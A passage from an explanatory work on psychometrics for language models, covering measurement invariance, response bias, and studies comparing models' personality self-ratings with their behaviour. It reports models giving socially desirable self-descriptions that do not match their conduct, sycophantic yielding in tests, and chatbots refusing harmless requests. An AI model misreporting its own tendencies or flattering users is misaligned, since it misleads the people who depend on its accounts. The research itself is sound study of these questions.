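Most of the personality scores quoted so far, including GPT-5's 4.27 for agreeableness, come from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people and tested on them. Before comparing a model's score with a person's, a researcher needs evidence that the questions measure the same traits in both.

### When two scores are comparable

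Psychologists usually assume that each answer rises or falls with the trait in a straight line:

answer to item i = intercept + loading × trait + error

In symbols, Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ. This is the factor model from the dictionary studies with an added intercept, αᵢ, which is the average answer of people whose trait level, ξ, is zero. The error, εᵢ, covers everything else that affects an answer, such as misreading the question. Suppose researchers set zero at the human average and measure the trait in standard deviations. If the item "I sympathize with others' feelings" has an intercept of 3.7 and a loading, λᵢ, of 0.5, people of average agreeableness would answer 3.7 on average, and people one standard deviation above them would answer 4.2.

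Measurement invariance requires this relation to be the same in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, restate the definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of answers, y is a particular amount of the trait and g is a group. This means that once we know how much of the trait someone has, knowing their group does not help us predict their answers. The groups may still differ in the trait itself. For example, nurses could be more agreeable than tax inspectors on average, and the test would still be invariant as long as equally agreeable nurses and inspectors tended to give the same answers.

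This is a demanding condition, so researchers also test for weaker forms. They first check whether the same factor model fits each group's answers separately. If it does, they test how many of its parameters can be equal in both groups.

| Form of invariance | What is equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metric | Loadings | How the trait relates to other things, such as job performance |
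| Scalar | Loadings and intercepts | Average scores |
| Uniqueness | Loadings, intercepts and the amount of error | Average scores and how precisely the test measures each group |

Using questionnaire scores to call a system more agreeable than every human requires at least scalar invariance. As an invented example of what can happen without it, suppose the average answer on an agreeableness questionnaire is 3 + 0.8 × trait for people but 4.2 + 0.2 × trait for AI assistants, perhaps because post-training teaches assistants to endorse warm statements regardless of how they behave.

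| Agreeableness (0 = human average) | Person's score | Assistant's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

A very agreeable person (1.5) and an assistant of average agreeableness (0) both score 4.2. The scores can also put respondents in the wrong order. A disagreeable assistant (−1) scores 4.0, higher than a fairly agreeable person (1), who scores 3.8.

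In practice, researchers don't know these formulas because they can't observe the trait directly. They estimate the loadings from how answers to different questions correlate across many respondents. A single model answering once provides no correlations, so every study has to decide what counts as a group of respondents. Some researchers use many characters played by one model and others use many models, which partly explains why they disagree about whether the questionnaires work.

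### Evidence that the scores are valid

The most thorough defense of the questionnaires is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), by a team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. Fitz and colleagues later adapted the team's adjective method. The team tested five versions of Google's PaLM. To get varied answers, they put one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes," before each question. They also used five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer options. Each of the 1,250 combinations (50 × 5 × 5) served as one respondent.

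Every respondent answered 419 questions from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, a 44-item one and 11 tests of related characteristics. The model received each question separately, so its earlier answers could not influence later ones.

The team checked whether answers about the same trait were consistent (reliability) and whether the two Big Five questionnaires agreed about each trait (convergent validity). Extraversion scores on one questionnaire should also correlate more strongly with extraversion on the other than with, say, agreeableness (discriminant validity). The team required the difference between these correlations to average at least 0.40. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, and models with "Flan" in their names had extra training in following instructions.

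| Model | Average correlation for the same trait | Average lead over correlations with other traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The base model's scores correlated more strongly with the wrong traits than with the right ones, so they were not valid measures of its traits. The largest model did well, although its scores for different traits still had correlations of about 0.39 in absolute value. Its scores were also related as expected to its results on many of the 11 other tests. Using adjectives to describe a personality to the model at one of nine levels changed both its self-ratings and the social media posts it wrote.

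The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and covers 18 models. It again reports that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models under some prompts, and that the evidence is stronger for larger models and those trained to follow instructions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes the work as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for popular chatbots.

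The method seems to work for the characters a model plays. A character that comes across as outgoing on one questionnaire usually does on the other too. But all 1,250 respondents in the PaLM experiment were roles played by the same network, so their correlations can't show how agreeable the default assistant is. They also don't show that the items have the same intercepts in models as in people. Serapio-García himself warns, in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

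Other researchers have found that models' profiles are fairly stable. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent profiles, with personality traits more stable than answers about psychological symptoms. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), repeated tests contained stable information about which model was answering, but models were harder to recognize by their profiles in another language. Stability rules out purely random answering, but it doesn't establish validity, because a bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is stable too. The first paper acknowledges that the profiles may reflect common patterns in language, and the second describes the validity of human questionnaires for models as provisional.

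### Agreeing with opposite statements

Many questionnaires include reversed items, which describe the low end of a trait. An extraversion scale might contain both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Before averaging, researchers subtract the answers to reversed items from 6, so that a 2 for "I am introverted" counts as a 4 for extraversion.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) measures "agree bias", the average score on ordinary items minus the average flipped score on reversed ones. Someone who answers 4 to "I am extraverted" and 2 to "I am introverted", which flips to 4, has a bias of 4 − 4 = 0. Someone who answers 4 to both has a bias of 4 − 2 = 2, because the second answer flips to 2.

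Across about a million people who took a 50-item test online, the average bias toward agreeing with opposite statements was close to zero. It was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4. About one person in nine had a larger bias than GPT-4, so GPT-4's was not clearly abnormal. All three models are very old, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 left open whether later models would stop agreeing with opposite statements.

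Sühr and colleagues then looked for the five factors in the models' answers to a 60-item questionnaire, given under 100 personas taken from the PaLM study. In people's answers, the items for each trait form a block, and reversed items point in the opposite direction from the others. No model's answers formed five clean blocks, although GPT-4's partly separated ordinary from reversed items.

Sühr and colleagues also measured how well the five-factor model fitted the answers. On an index where 0.95 counts as acceptable, it scored between 0.53 and 0.58 for GPT-4 and at most 0.36 for the other two language models. But it scored only 0.71 on human answers to the 50-item test, so a refined version of the five-factor model provides better evidence. This version gave each trait three narrower parts and added a factor for the habit of agreeing. It fitted human answers acceptably or nearly so, but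 the software could not find a solution for any language model's answers. Because the questionnaire had failed this preliminary check, the researchers could not test for metric or scalar invariance.

Both teams used personas but reached opposite conclusions. Sühr and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have been better at imitating human variety, or that the 300-item questionnaire may work better than the shorter one. The teams also set different standards. GPT-4's answers had a reliability of at least 0.90, which looks excellent, but the factor model used to calculate it did not fit. Items can be consistent with one another without measuring the intended trait.

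### How a constant answer produces an ordinary score

Reversed items help researchers detect careless answering, but they can also make it look like a normal personality. If a program answers 5 to every item on a ten-item questionnaire with a 1-to-5 scale and five reversed items, the ordinary items add 5 × 5 = 25 points. Each reversed item is scored 6 − 5 = 1, so together they add 5 points. The average is 30 / 10 = 3, the middle of the scale.

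The program would get the same score by always answering 1. If p is the share of reversed items and c is the constant answer, the score is

score = (1 − p) × c + p × (6 − c)

which equals 3 whenever p is one half. The table gives the result for other questionnaires. The middle column uses the proportion in the neuroticism scale of the 300-item questionnaire, where 27 of 60 items are reversed.

| Answer to every item | No items reversed | 27 of 60 reversed | Half reversed |
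| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

In one reference sample that *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* cites, people's averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A program that ignores the questions and always answers 3 could therefore pass for a fairly typical person. For this reason, the paper objects to studies that conclude a model's personality is human-like by comparing its average with the human average. Almost any result of such a comparison can be read as evidence of a personality, because a difference can count as "a different personality" and a similarity can count as a human-like one, even though it may come from a constant answer.

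Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. These five were small or medium-sized, the largest with about 30 billion parameters.

### Separating a trait from an answering habit

Most models are not so extreme, but they may still lean towards one end of the answer scale whatever the question is. Meyer and colleagues call this response bias and give a simple way to separate it from the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5,

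average answer to ordinary items = trait + bias

average answer to reversed items = 6 − trait + bias

A higher trait level moves the two averages apart, while bias moves both in the same direction. Solving the equations gives

trait = 3 + (ordinary − reversed) / 2

bias = (ordinary + reversed) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model averages 4.5 on ordinary agreeableness items and 3.5 on reversed ones. Its estimated agreeableness is 3 + (4.5 − 3.5) / 2 = 3.5, and its bias is (4.5 + 3.5) / 2 − 3 = 1. The ordinary items alone would give it a score of 4.5, which is very agreeable, while the reversed items alone would give it 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, which is slightly disagreeable.

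The same equations show whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in the bias. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", so the two averages for neuroticism correlated at −0.82 among 20,993 people. Among the 56 models, the correlation was +0.68, meaning that models that agreed more with statements about worrying also tended to agree more with statements about staying calm.

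The share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + r) / 2, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, the share is 9% in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, it ranges from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models.

This is strong evidence against ranking models by their questionnaire scores, but bias can account for a high percentage of the differences between models either because bias varies a lot or because the trait hardly varies. Suppose bias has the same variance, 0.05, in people and models, but the trait has a variance of 0.50 in people and 0.01 in models. Bias then accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 83% of those between models. Post-training makes assistants alike, so low trait variance could explain part of the result.

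It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models' bias was also larger in absolute terms. Across the personality and risk scales that allowed the comparison, bias averaged 0.48 for openly available models and 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. It was 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. The questionnaires may therefore work better for leading models than the headline percentages suggest, although ten models are too few to be sure.

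Meyer and colleagues also found that high reliability can result from bias. Across 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking, the larger the share of reversed items, the less consistent the models' answers seemed (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). With few or no reversed items, reliability reached 0.85 to 0.96. With about half the items reversed, the answers hardly correlated. A model that leans towards high answers will give them consistently when the items aren't reversed, which looks just like a strong trait.

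This bias is hard to explain. Sühr and colleagues thought post-training might cause it, because the people who rate models' answers may prefer agreement, but some models in the larger sample leaned towards disagreeing. Random noise does not explain it either, because the bias was stable within each model, especially within one questionnaire. It can therefore also produce a stable profile that might look like a personality.

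This doesn't contradict the results for PaLM, because Meyer and colleagues tested each model without assigning it a persona. One model can answer coherently as many different characters even though the default answers of different models vary mainly in how they use the scale. The default answers matter more for claims about superhuman traits, because people who call an assistant extraordinarily agreeable usually mean its normal behavior rather than a role it can play.

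### Whether models differ along the same five traits

In a larger study, *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared five Big Five questionnaires and gave the most suitable one to 244 models from 49 families. The original items did not describe models adequately. For example, "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life. Items the researchers adapted for language models reached an acceptable standard.

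Even with the better wording, the models' scores did not have the structure found in human scores. Scores on four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so the four were practically one trait. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Comparisons of models before and after post-training suggested that the training moved scores towards socially desirable traits.

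Low variation between assistants can hide a factor, as in the earlier example with "talkative" and "outgoing", but it normally weakens correlations, and these were extremely strong. One possible explanation is that the models differ mainly in how closely their answers resemble those of an ideal assistant, who is kind, careful and calm. A model's agreeableness score would then add almost no information to its conscientiousness score.

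The 3% figure appears to conflict with *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, which reports that the identity of the model explains substantial variation. Both could be right, because the two studies used different tests and a percentage of variance depends on what else varied in the experiment. Questionnaires may not be the only reason models look similar. Jo (2026) examined which traits leading model families express, instead of asking them to rate themselves, and found that they also converge on this measure.

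*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* concludes that researchers should identify AI-specific traits and build tests for them. Meyer and colleagues point to early attempts, including one that has a model judge more than 100,000 words instead of answering a questionnaire, and separates its particular pattern of judgments from its general bias. This seems the right way to learn how models differ from one another. Comparing models with people would still require some items that work the same way in both groups.

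### Socially desirable answers

People often describe themselves too favorably, especially when they expect to be judged. In 2024, Salecha, Eichstaedt and colleagues examined whether language models do the same on personality tests. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that they do, and more than people typically do.

A bias towards flattering answers is harder to detect than a habit of agreeing, because balancing ordinary and reversed items doesn't cancel it. If a model's real agreeableness is 3.5 and it has no response bias, it would average 3.5 on ordinary items and 2.5 on reversed ones. If it shifts every answer one point towards the more flattering end, those averages become 4.5 and 1.5. The formulas then give an agreeableness of 3 + 3 / 2 = 4.5, which is one point too high, and a bias of 6 / 2 − 3 = 0, so the questionnaire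 doesn't detect the error.

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that social desirability would appear in their analysis as variation in the trait. Tests of measurement invariance can also miss social desirability. If every model makes the same shift on every item, their answers will look exactly like those of a more agreeable group.

A flattering answer may be accurate. Developers train assistants to be considerate, so an assistant that calls itself considerate may be describing its conduct correctly. But it may have learned the description from its training conversations without learning the conduct equally well. Researchers need evidence of how the model behaves to tell these cases apart.

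### The report that 31 models rate themselves above typical humans

In June 2026, the blog Marginal Revolution passed on a finding, in *What do the AIs think of us?*, that every leading model rated the typical human as more neurotic, less open, less agreeable and less conscientious than itself. The gap for neuroticism was 1.69 points on a 5-point scale. According to the post, 31 models from seven companies gave very similar answers.

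Both findings come from Personality Bench, a dataset published by EarthPilot. The group's *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?* explains that models answered 13 questionnaires, once as themselves and once as a typical human. The group collected 129,720 answers for $89.67. The finding about similarity between models covers 31 models. EarthPilot says the comparison with humans holds for "every cutting-edge model" but doesn't give a number, so it is not clear that all 31 rated themselves above people.

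When a model rates both itself and a typical human, the comparison does not involve any human answers, because the typical human's score is the model's own guess. If a model gives itself 1.5 for neuroticism and gives the typical human 3.2, the gap is 1.7 whether the real human average is 3.2 or 2.7. The result might be useful to somebody who studies how models portray people, since people may come across as more anxious in writing than they are in daily life.

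The same network wrote both sets of answers, each in a different role. Post-training makes the assistant calm and helpful, so the model would be expected to write calmer answers for it than for an ordinary person. A novelist who filled in a questionnaire as a saint and then as his neighbor would also produce a large gap, but the gap wouldn't be evidence that the novelist or the neighbor is a saint.

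EarthPilot may have made the answers more consistent by asking many questions at once. It sent 4,324 requests, averaging 30 questions each. Tosato and colleagues found that the largest models answer more consistently when their earlier answers remain in the context. Asking each question separately, as the PaLM researchers did, avoids the problem.

Not all the self-ratings were flattering. EarthPilot describes the 31 models overall as low in "dark" traits, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.29 for narcissism. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 2.00. According to the title of a draft article, Mistral Large "Filled In Every Bubble at the Top of the Scale", as one would expect from a strong response bias.

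Even an accurate comparison with a typical human would show only that a model is better than average. Many people would also rate themselves as kinder and more careful than the typical person, some of them correctly. EarthPilot reports an agreeableness score of 5.00 for a version of Claude Opus, which is the top of the scale, but people can reach that score too.

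## Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does

EarthPilot's agreeableness score of 5.00 for a version of Claude Opus would be informative if models that describe themselves as agreeable also treated people better than other models do. Researchers have tested for this kind of link by comparing models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in tasks and conversations.

### How well traits predict behavior in people

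The human standard for comparison is low. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites Mischel and others for the finding that a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behavior. If the trait and the behavior both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means that the more extraverted of two dinner guests will talk more about 56% of the time.

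Averages over many occasions are easier to predict because they are more reliable. Suppose talking at dinner is as variable as the daily extraversion ratings described earlier, with a reliability of 0.16 for one occasion and 0.79 for the average of 20. Over 20 dinners, the correlation rises from 0.20 to about 0.44 (0.20 × √(0.79 / 0.16)), and the more extraverted guest talks more in total about 65% of the time.

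Specific questions also predict behavior better than general ones. According to a meta-analysis that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, people's intentions to do a particular thing correlate at about 0.47 with whether they do it. For example, someone's intention to go running on Tuesday is better evidence that she will run that day than her description of herself as disciplined.

A weak correlation on one task is therefore no reason to dismiss a model's questionnaire score, since people's scores do little better.

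### Big Five scores and behavior in tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old. The researchers then gave the models four tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards win points and bad ones lose them. In a test of stereotyping, it matched names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". In a test of honesty, it answered factual questions and said how confident it was, then rated its confidence again on review. In a test of sycophancy, it judged a moral dilemma, then saw it again after a user had taken the opposite view. Research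 on people suggests which traits should go with which behavior; extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks.

About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Only about 5% should have been if the scores were unrelated to behavior, so the scores may carry some information about what a model does. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Someone who chose a model for its high self-regulation score, hoping for less stereotyping, could easily get a model that stereotypes more.

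The largest models did somewhat better. When all links were counted, significant or not, their direction matched that found in humans in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3's figure was clearly above chance, and with 12 models, luck alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested whether they could tell from a model's scores that it had received this instruction. For the prompt style they highlight, each extra standard deviation of self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the instruction by about 52 (coefficient 3.95; e³·⁹⁵ ≈ 52), while each extra standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. One of the other prompt styles did significantly increase sycophancy, so the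 instruction affected sycophancy, but not reliably. Similarly, an instruction to show self-regulation raised the models' self-rated self-regulation but didn't detectably change how many risks they took.

This seems to conflict with Fitz and colleagues' finding that all five of their models gave in less often when a prompt described them as disagreeable. One possible explanation is that post-training already makes assistants agreeable, so a prompt can lower their agreeableness more than it can raise it. The tasks also differed, since Fitz and colleagues challenged models on factual questions rather than moral dilemmas.

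A model's steady and coherent description of itself is poor evidence that it will behave that way. Han and colleagues found that post-training made most of the models' trait scores steadier, but the scores still didn't reliably predict what the models did. This may be because the Big Five are too broad to predict how a model plays a card game, or because the models did the tasks in new conversations, with no record of how they had described themselves.

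### Asking about a specific intention

Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, tested both explanations on 11 models and the same four kinds of task. They compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts what a person will do from their attitudes and intentions towards that specific act. A Big Five question might ask whether the model is cautious, while a planned-behavior question might ask whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game.

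Each model answered under 54 combinations of settings, such as the instructions and the amount of randomness. The task followed the questions in the same conversation in half of the experiment and came in a new conversation in the other half. The table gives the average correlation between the most relevant specific answers and behavior.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
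| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the correlations for honesty, sycophancy and the card game averaged 0.40, close to the 0.47 for people's intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only about 0.07. Of 88 correlations between Big Five traits and tasks, 3 were significant, fewer than the roughly 4 expected by chance, and only 1 of the 3 was in the predicted direction.

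The result for sycophancy shows why the separate conversations matter. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two setups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behavior was uncorrelated (−0.02). Each version of the questions described a way of behaving, and a model that had just assessed it tended to adopt it, so its behavior later in the same conversation reveals little about how it usually behaves.

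Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive average correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen 235B, the apparent exception in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models 30 different characters to play usually made their self-descriptions steadier, but it didn't restore the link with behavior in any of the nine models that had lacked it.

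The negative correlations for stereotyping mean that models produced more stereotyped answers under settings in which they expressed a stronger intention to avoid them. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreeing with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. A tester could use the questionnaire scores to predict stereotyping by reversing them. But the scores are misleading as self-descriptions, and anyone who took them at face value would pick the settings that produce more stereotyping.

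These experiments show that at least some of what a model reports about itself is connected with its conduct. Honesty is the best example, since most of the correlation remained in separate conversations. But the questions that predicted behavior each concern one act in one setting, such as turning over cards in a game. They measure an intention rather than a personality trait, which has to cover many acts in many settings.

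The design is also limited as a test of traits. Kocielnik and colleagues correlated answers with behavior within each model, and Han and colleagues did much the same in their single-model comparisons. This tests whether a model behaves more cautiously under the settings in which it calls itself more cautious. If caution is a lasting trait of the model, it should hardly change between settings, leaving little variation for the questionnaire to predict. The human figure of 0.20 comes from differences between people, so the equivalent test needs many different models.

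### Questions written for language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, also compared questionnaire scores with behavior, but replaced the human traits with ones based on how chatbots behave. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras wrote 240 statements about habits that researchers had documented in chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested detail. One reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Each model rated each statement 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the ratings produced five factors, which are measured by 100 of the statements.

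To sample behavior, Contreras sent each of the 25 models 20 everyday requests five times, collecting 2,500 replies. 151 people rated 300 of these on the five factors. Three leading models also rated the full set, each skipping replies from its own developer's models. The table shows how the models' self-ratings correlated with the human ratings, and how well human and model judges agreed.

| Factor | What a high score indicates | Self-rating and human rating | Human and model judges |
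| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, organizes its answers | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds its own judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help | 0.40 | 0.53 |

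The self-ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average. At that level, if two models are compared on a factor, the one that rates itself higher would also get the higher human rating about 53% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself almost 2 standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

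Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of this. Contreras estimated their reliability by randomly splitting each model's ratings in half and comparing the halves. If the self-ratings are almost perfectly consistent, the highest observable correlation is roughly the square root of the human ratings' reliability. For guardedness, that is √0.62, or about 0.79, but the observed correlation was slightly negative.

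The 0.40 correlation for verbosity is better than it looks, because the ceiling there is only √0.31, or about 0.56. Dividing 0.40 by this ceiling gives an estimate of about 0.7 for a noise-free comparison. But with only 25 models, the 95% interval around the 0.40 is wide, from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity also had almost no relation to how many words a model wrote (0.12). The self-ratings may partly reflect how padded a model's answers seem to readers, but they don't reliably indicate how long those answers are.

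Each model's human score combined ratings of 7 to 19 different replies, so the models' average of 0.09 is more fairly compared with the 0.44 calculated for dinner guests' behavior over many occasions than with the 0.20 for people. Even the top of the 95% interval for the models' average, 0.18, is well below 0.44.

Replacing human traits with traits suited to chatbots therefore does not alone make self-reports predict behavior. The questionnaire format could still be the problem, since a model may answer surveys differently from how it responds elsewhere. Contreras found some support for this using a second set of questions, which described a situation and asked the model to choose which of four replies it would give. These questions covered the same habits as the self-report statements, but the models' rankings on the two sets were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07).

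Developers can train a model so that its manner matches its self-description. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) used sample dialogues and questionnaire answers to train additions to three small models, which let the models take on any chosen Big Five profile. The models' scores followed the chosen profile closely, even on questionnaires left out of training. When people read dialogues between two characters played by one of the models, they correctly identified the character with more of a given trait 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the training was designed to produce this match, and the match is in how a character talks rather than what it does in a task.

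### Traits that observers can agree on

Models seem to differ in how cautious they are, even though their descriptions of themselves don't show it. In Contreras's data, human and model judges' ratings of how the models behaved correlated at 0.51 on average. The judges agreed most about guardedness, the factor on which people's ratings were also most reliable.

The agreement may be somewhat inflated, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of the model judges' scores, and a wider range tends to raise correlations. Model judges also have biases. Their verbosity ratings tracked word count much more closely than people's did (0.87 compared with 0.44). On responsiveness, the models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, perhaps because the judges and the models apply similar standards for a good assistant. A researcher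 who checked a questionnaire only against model judges could conclude that it predicts behavior even if its scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings of the same replies.

Measuring a trait reliably by observation takes many more human ratings than the 37 that the typical model had in this study. With those ratings, reliability was 0.62 for guardedness and 0.31 for deference. The reliability formula for averages implies that reaching 0.90 would take about 200 ratings per model for guardedness and about 740 for deference. Collecting that many is feasible, but these estimates assume that the additional ratings cover new replies as well as new raters.

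### Traits defined for machines

Observers need suitable traits on which to rate models. The method that produced the Big Five also works with words for machines. For *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (2020), Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues collected adjectives for voice assistants from a survey, a laboratory session and 30,000 online reviews. They added a list of human trait words and removed near-synonyms, which left 349 adjectives. Some of these, such as "robotic", are missing from the usual lists for people. Then 744 people each rated Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant.

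Factor analysis gave ten dimensions: dysfunctional, confrontational, unstable, serviceable, approachable, social-entertaining, social-inclined, social-assisting, self-conscious and artificial. They did not match the Big Five in number or content. The average ratings of three assistants can differ along at most two independent dimensions, because three points always lie on a plane, so most of the ten must come from differences in how people perceived the same assistant. The dimensions are useful for describing users' impressions, but they are not evidence that voice assistants themselves vary in ten ways.

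In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) combine human and machine traits into a model with seven dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, humor, honesty, artificiality and serviceability. Artificiality includes seeming mechanical and monotonous, and serviceability includes being informative, helpful and professional. They leave out skill at making jokes because they consider it an aptitude rather than a tendency.

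They tested the model in three experiments with 395 people in total. Participants talked to a chatbot that recommended films, watched a video of one handling a returned package, or used one to check suspicious emails. They then rated the chatbot on about 90 statements. Agreeableness, service orientation, humor, artificiality and Machiavellianism (being manipulative and controlling) emerged as separate factors in both the film and the email experiments. Conscientiousness emerged only in the film experiment, honesty only in the email experiment, and extraversion in neither. The package experiment had only 88 participants and produced no stable factors.

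The researchers had designed some film chatbots to be funnier and some email chatbots to be more machine-like. That alone could create a factor, as in the earlier cheerfulness example. But humor also emerged as a factor in the email experiment, and artificiality in the film experiment, even though the researchers hadn't manipulated those traits there, so these two factors probably reflect more than the design.

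Dregger and colleagues warn that a factor found in machine data may be an old trait under a new name. Three of the dimensions from Völkel and colleagues (approachable, social-inclined and social-assisting) look much like agreeableness. Contreras's boldness factor correlated at 0.53 with extraversion. The correlation was not significant after correction for testing 25 pairs of traits, but a study of only 25 models could easily miss a real overlap. Contreras also derived the five factors from the models' self-descriptions, which barely track conduct, so it remains to be shown that conduct varies along the same five dimensions. A factor analysis of observers' ratings of many models would test this more directly.

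### Dimensions without a human range

Traits designed for machines may describe models better than the Big Five do, but they can make it harder to compare models with people. One of Contreras's statements describes often pointing out that one is an AI without personal preferences. A chatbot that does this once a month does it more often than any sincere human. But people don't vary on this dimension, so there is no human range to exceed, and calling the chatbot "superhuman" would only repeat that it is a machine.

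Artificiality is a less clear case. Raters could score people on it, since callers sometimes describe a bored call-center worker as robotic. But a chatbot actually is a machine rather than a person who resembles one, so it would be unremarkable for it to seem more machine-like than every human.

People also vary in verbosity, guardedness and service orientation, as seen in how much they over-explain, turn down reasonable requests and help customers. Neither Contreras nor Dregger and colleagues measured this human range. Contreras's scores compare each model with the other 24, so Llama 4 Maverick's high rating for guardedness doesn't show whether it is more guarded than a cautious person. Dregger and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire has no reference sample yet.

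A researcher could fill this gap by asking people to answer Contreras's 20 requests in writing, then mixing their replies with the models' before raters see them. Models might well score higher than every person on verbosity, since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments wrote far longer messages than the debaters did.

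## What scoring above every human would require

Whether an AI system could score above every human on a trait depends on the scale. Most trait scores have an upper limit, unlike a word count, which makes it easy to check whether a chatbot writes more than every person. Even if psychologists had a valid conscientiousness questionnaire with measurement invariance, meaning that it worked equally well for people and AI systems, a system could not score above a person who already had the maximum score.

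### Percentiles and standard scores

An average answer of 4.2 on a questionnaire means little by itself. Psychologists interpret it by comparing it with the scores of a reference population, which gives a norm-referenced score. One kind is the percentile, the share of that population with a lower score. Another is the standard score, the distance from the population's average in standard deviations:

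z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

If the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7, a score of 4.2 has a z of 1. On a bell curve, that is the 84th percentile.

Neither percentiles nor standard scores are much use for describing an extreme system. A system would score above 100% of people whether it was slightly or vastly more conscientious than the most conscientious person. Standard scores have no fixed maximum, but they come from raw scores, so the highest possible raw score on the questionnaire limits them. The AI researcher Togelius (2023), in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, points out that nobody can score an IQ of 500, however many questions they get right. With the usual mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15, that would be almost 27 standard deviations above average.

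### How many people reach the top

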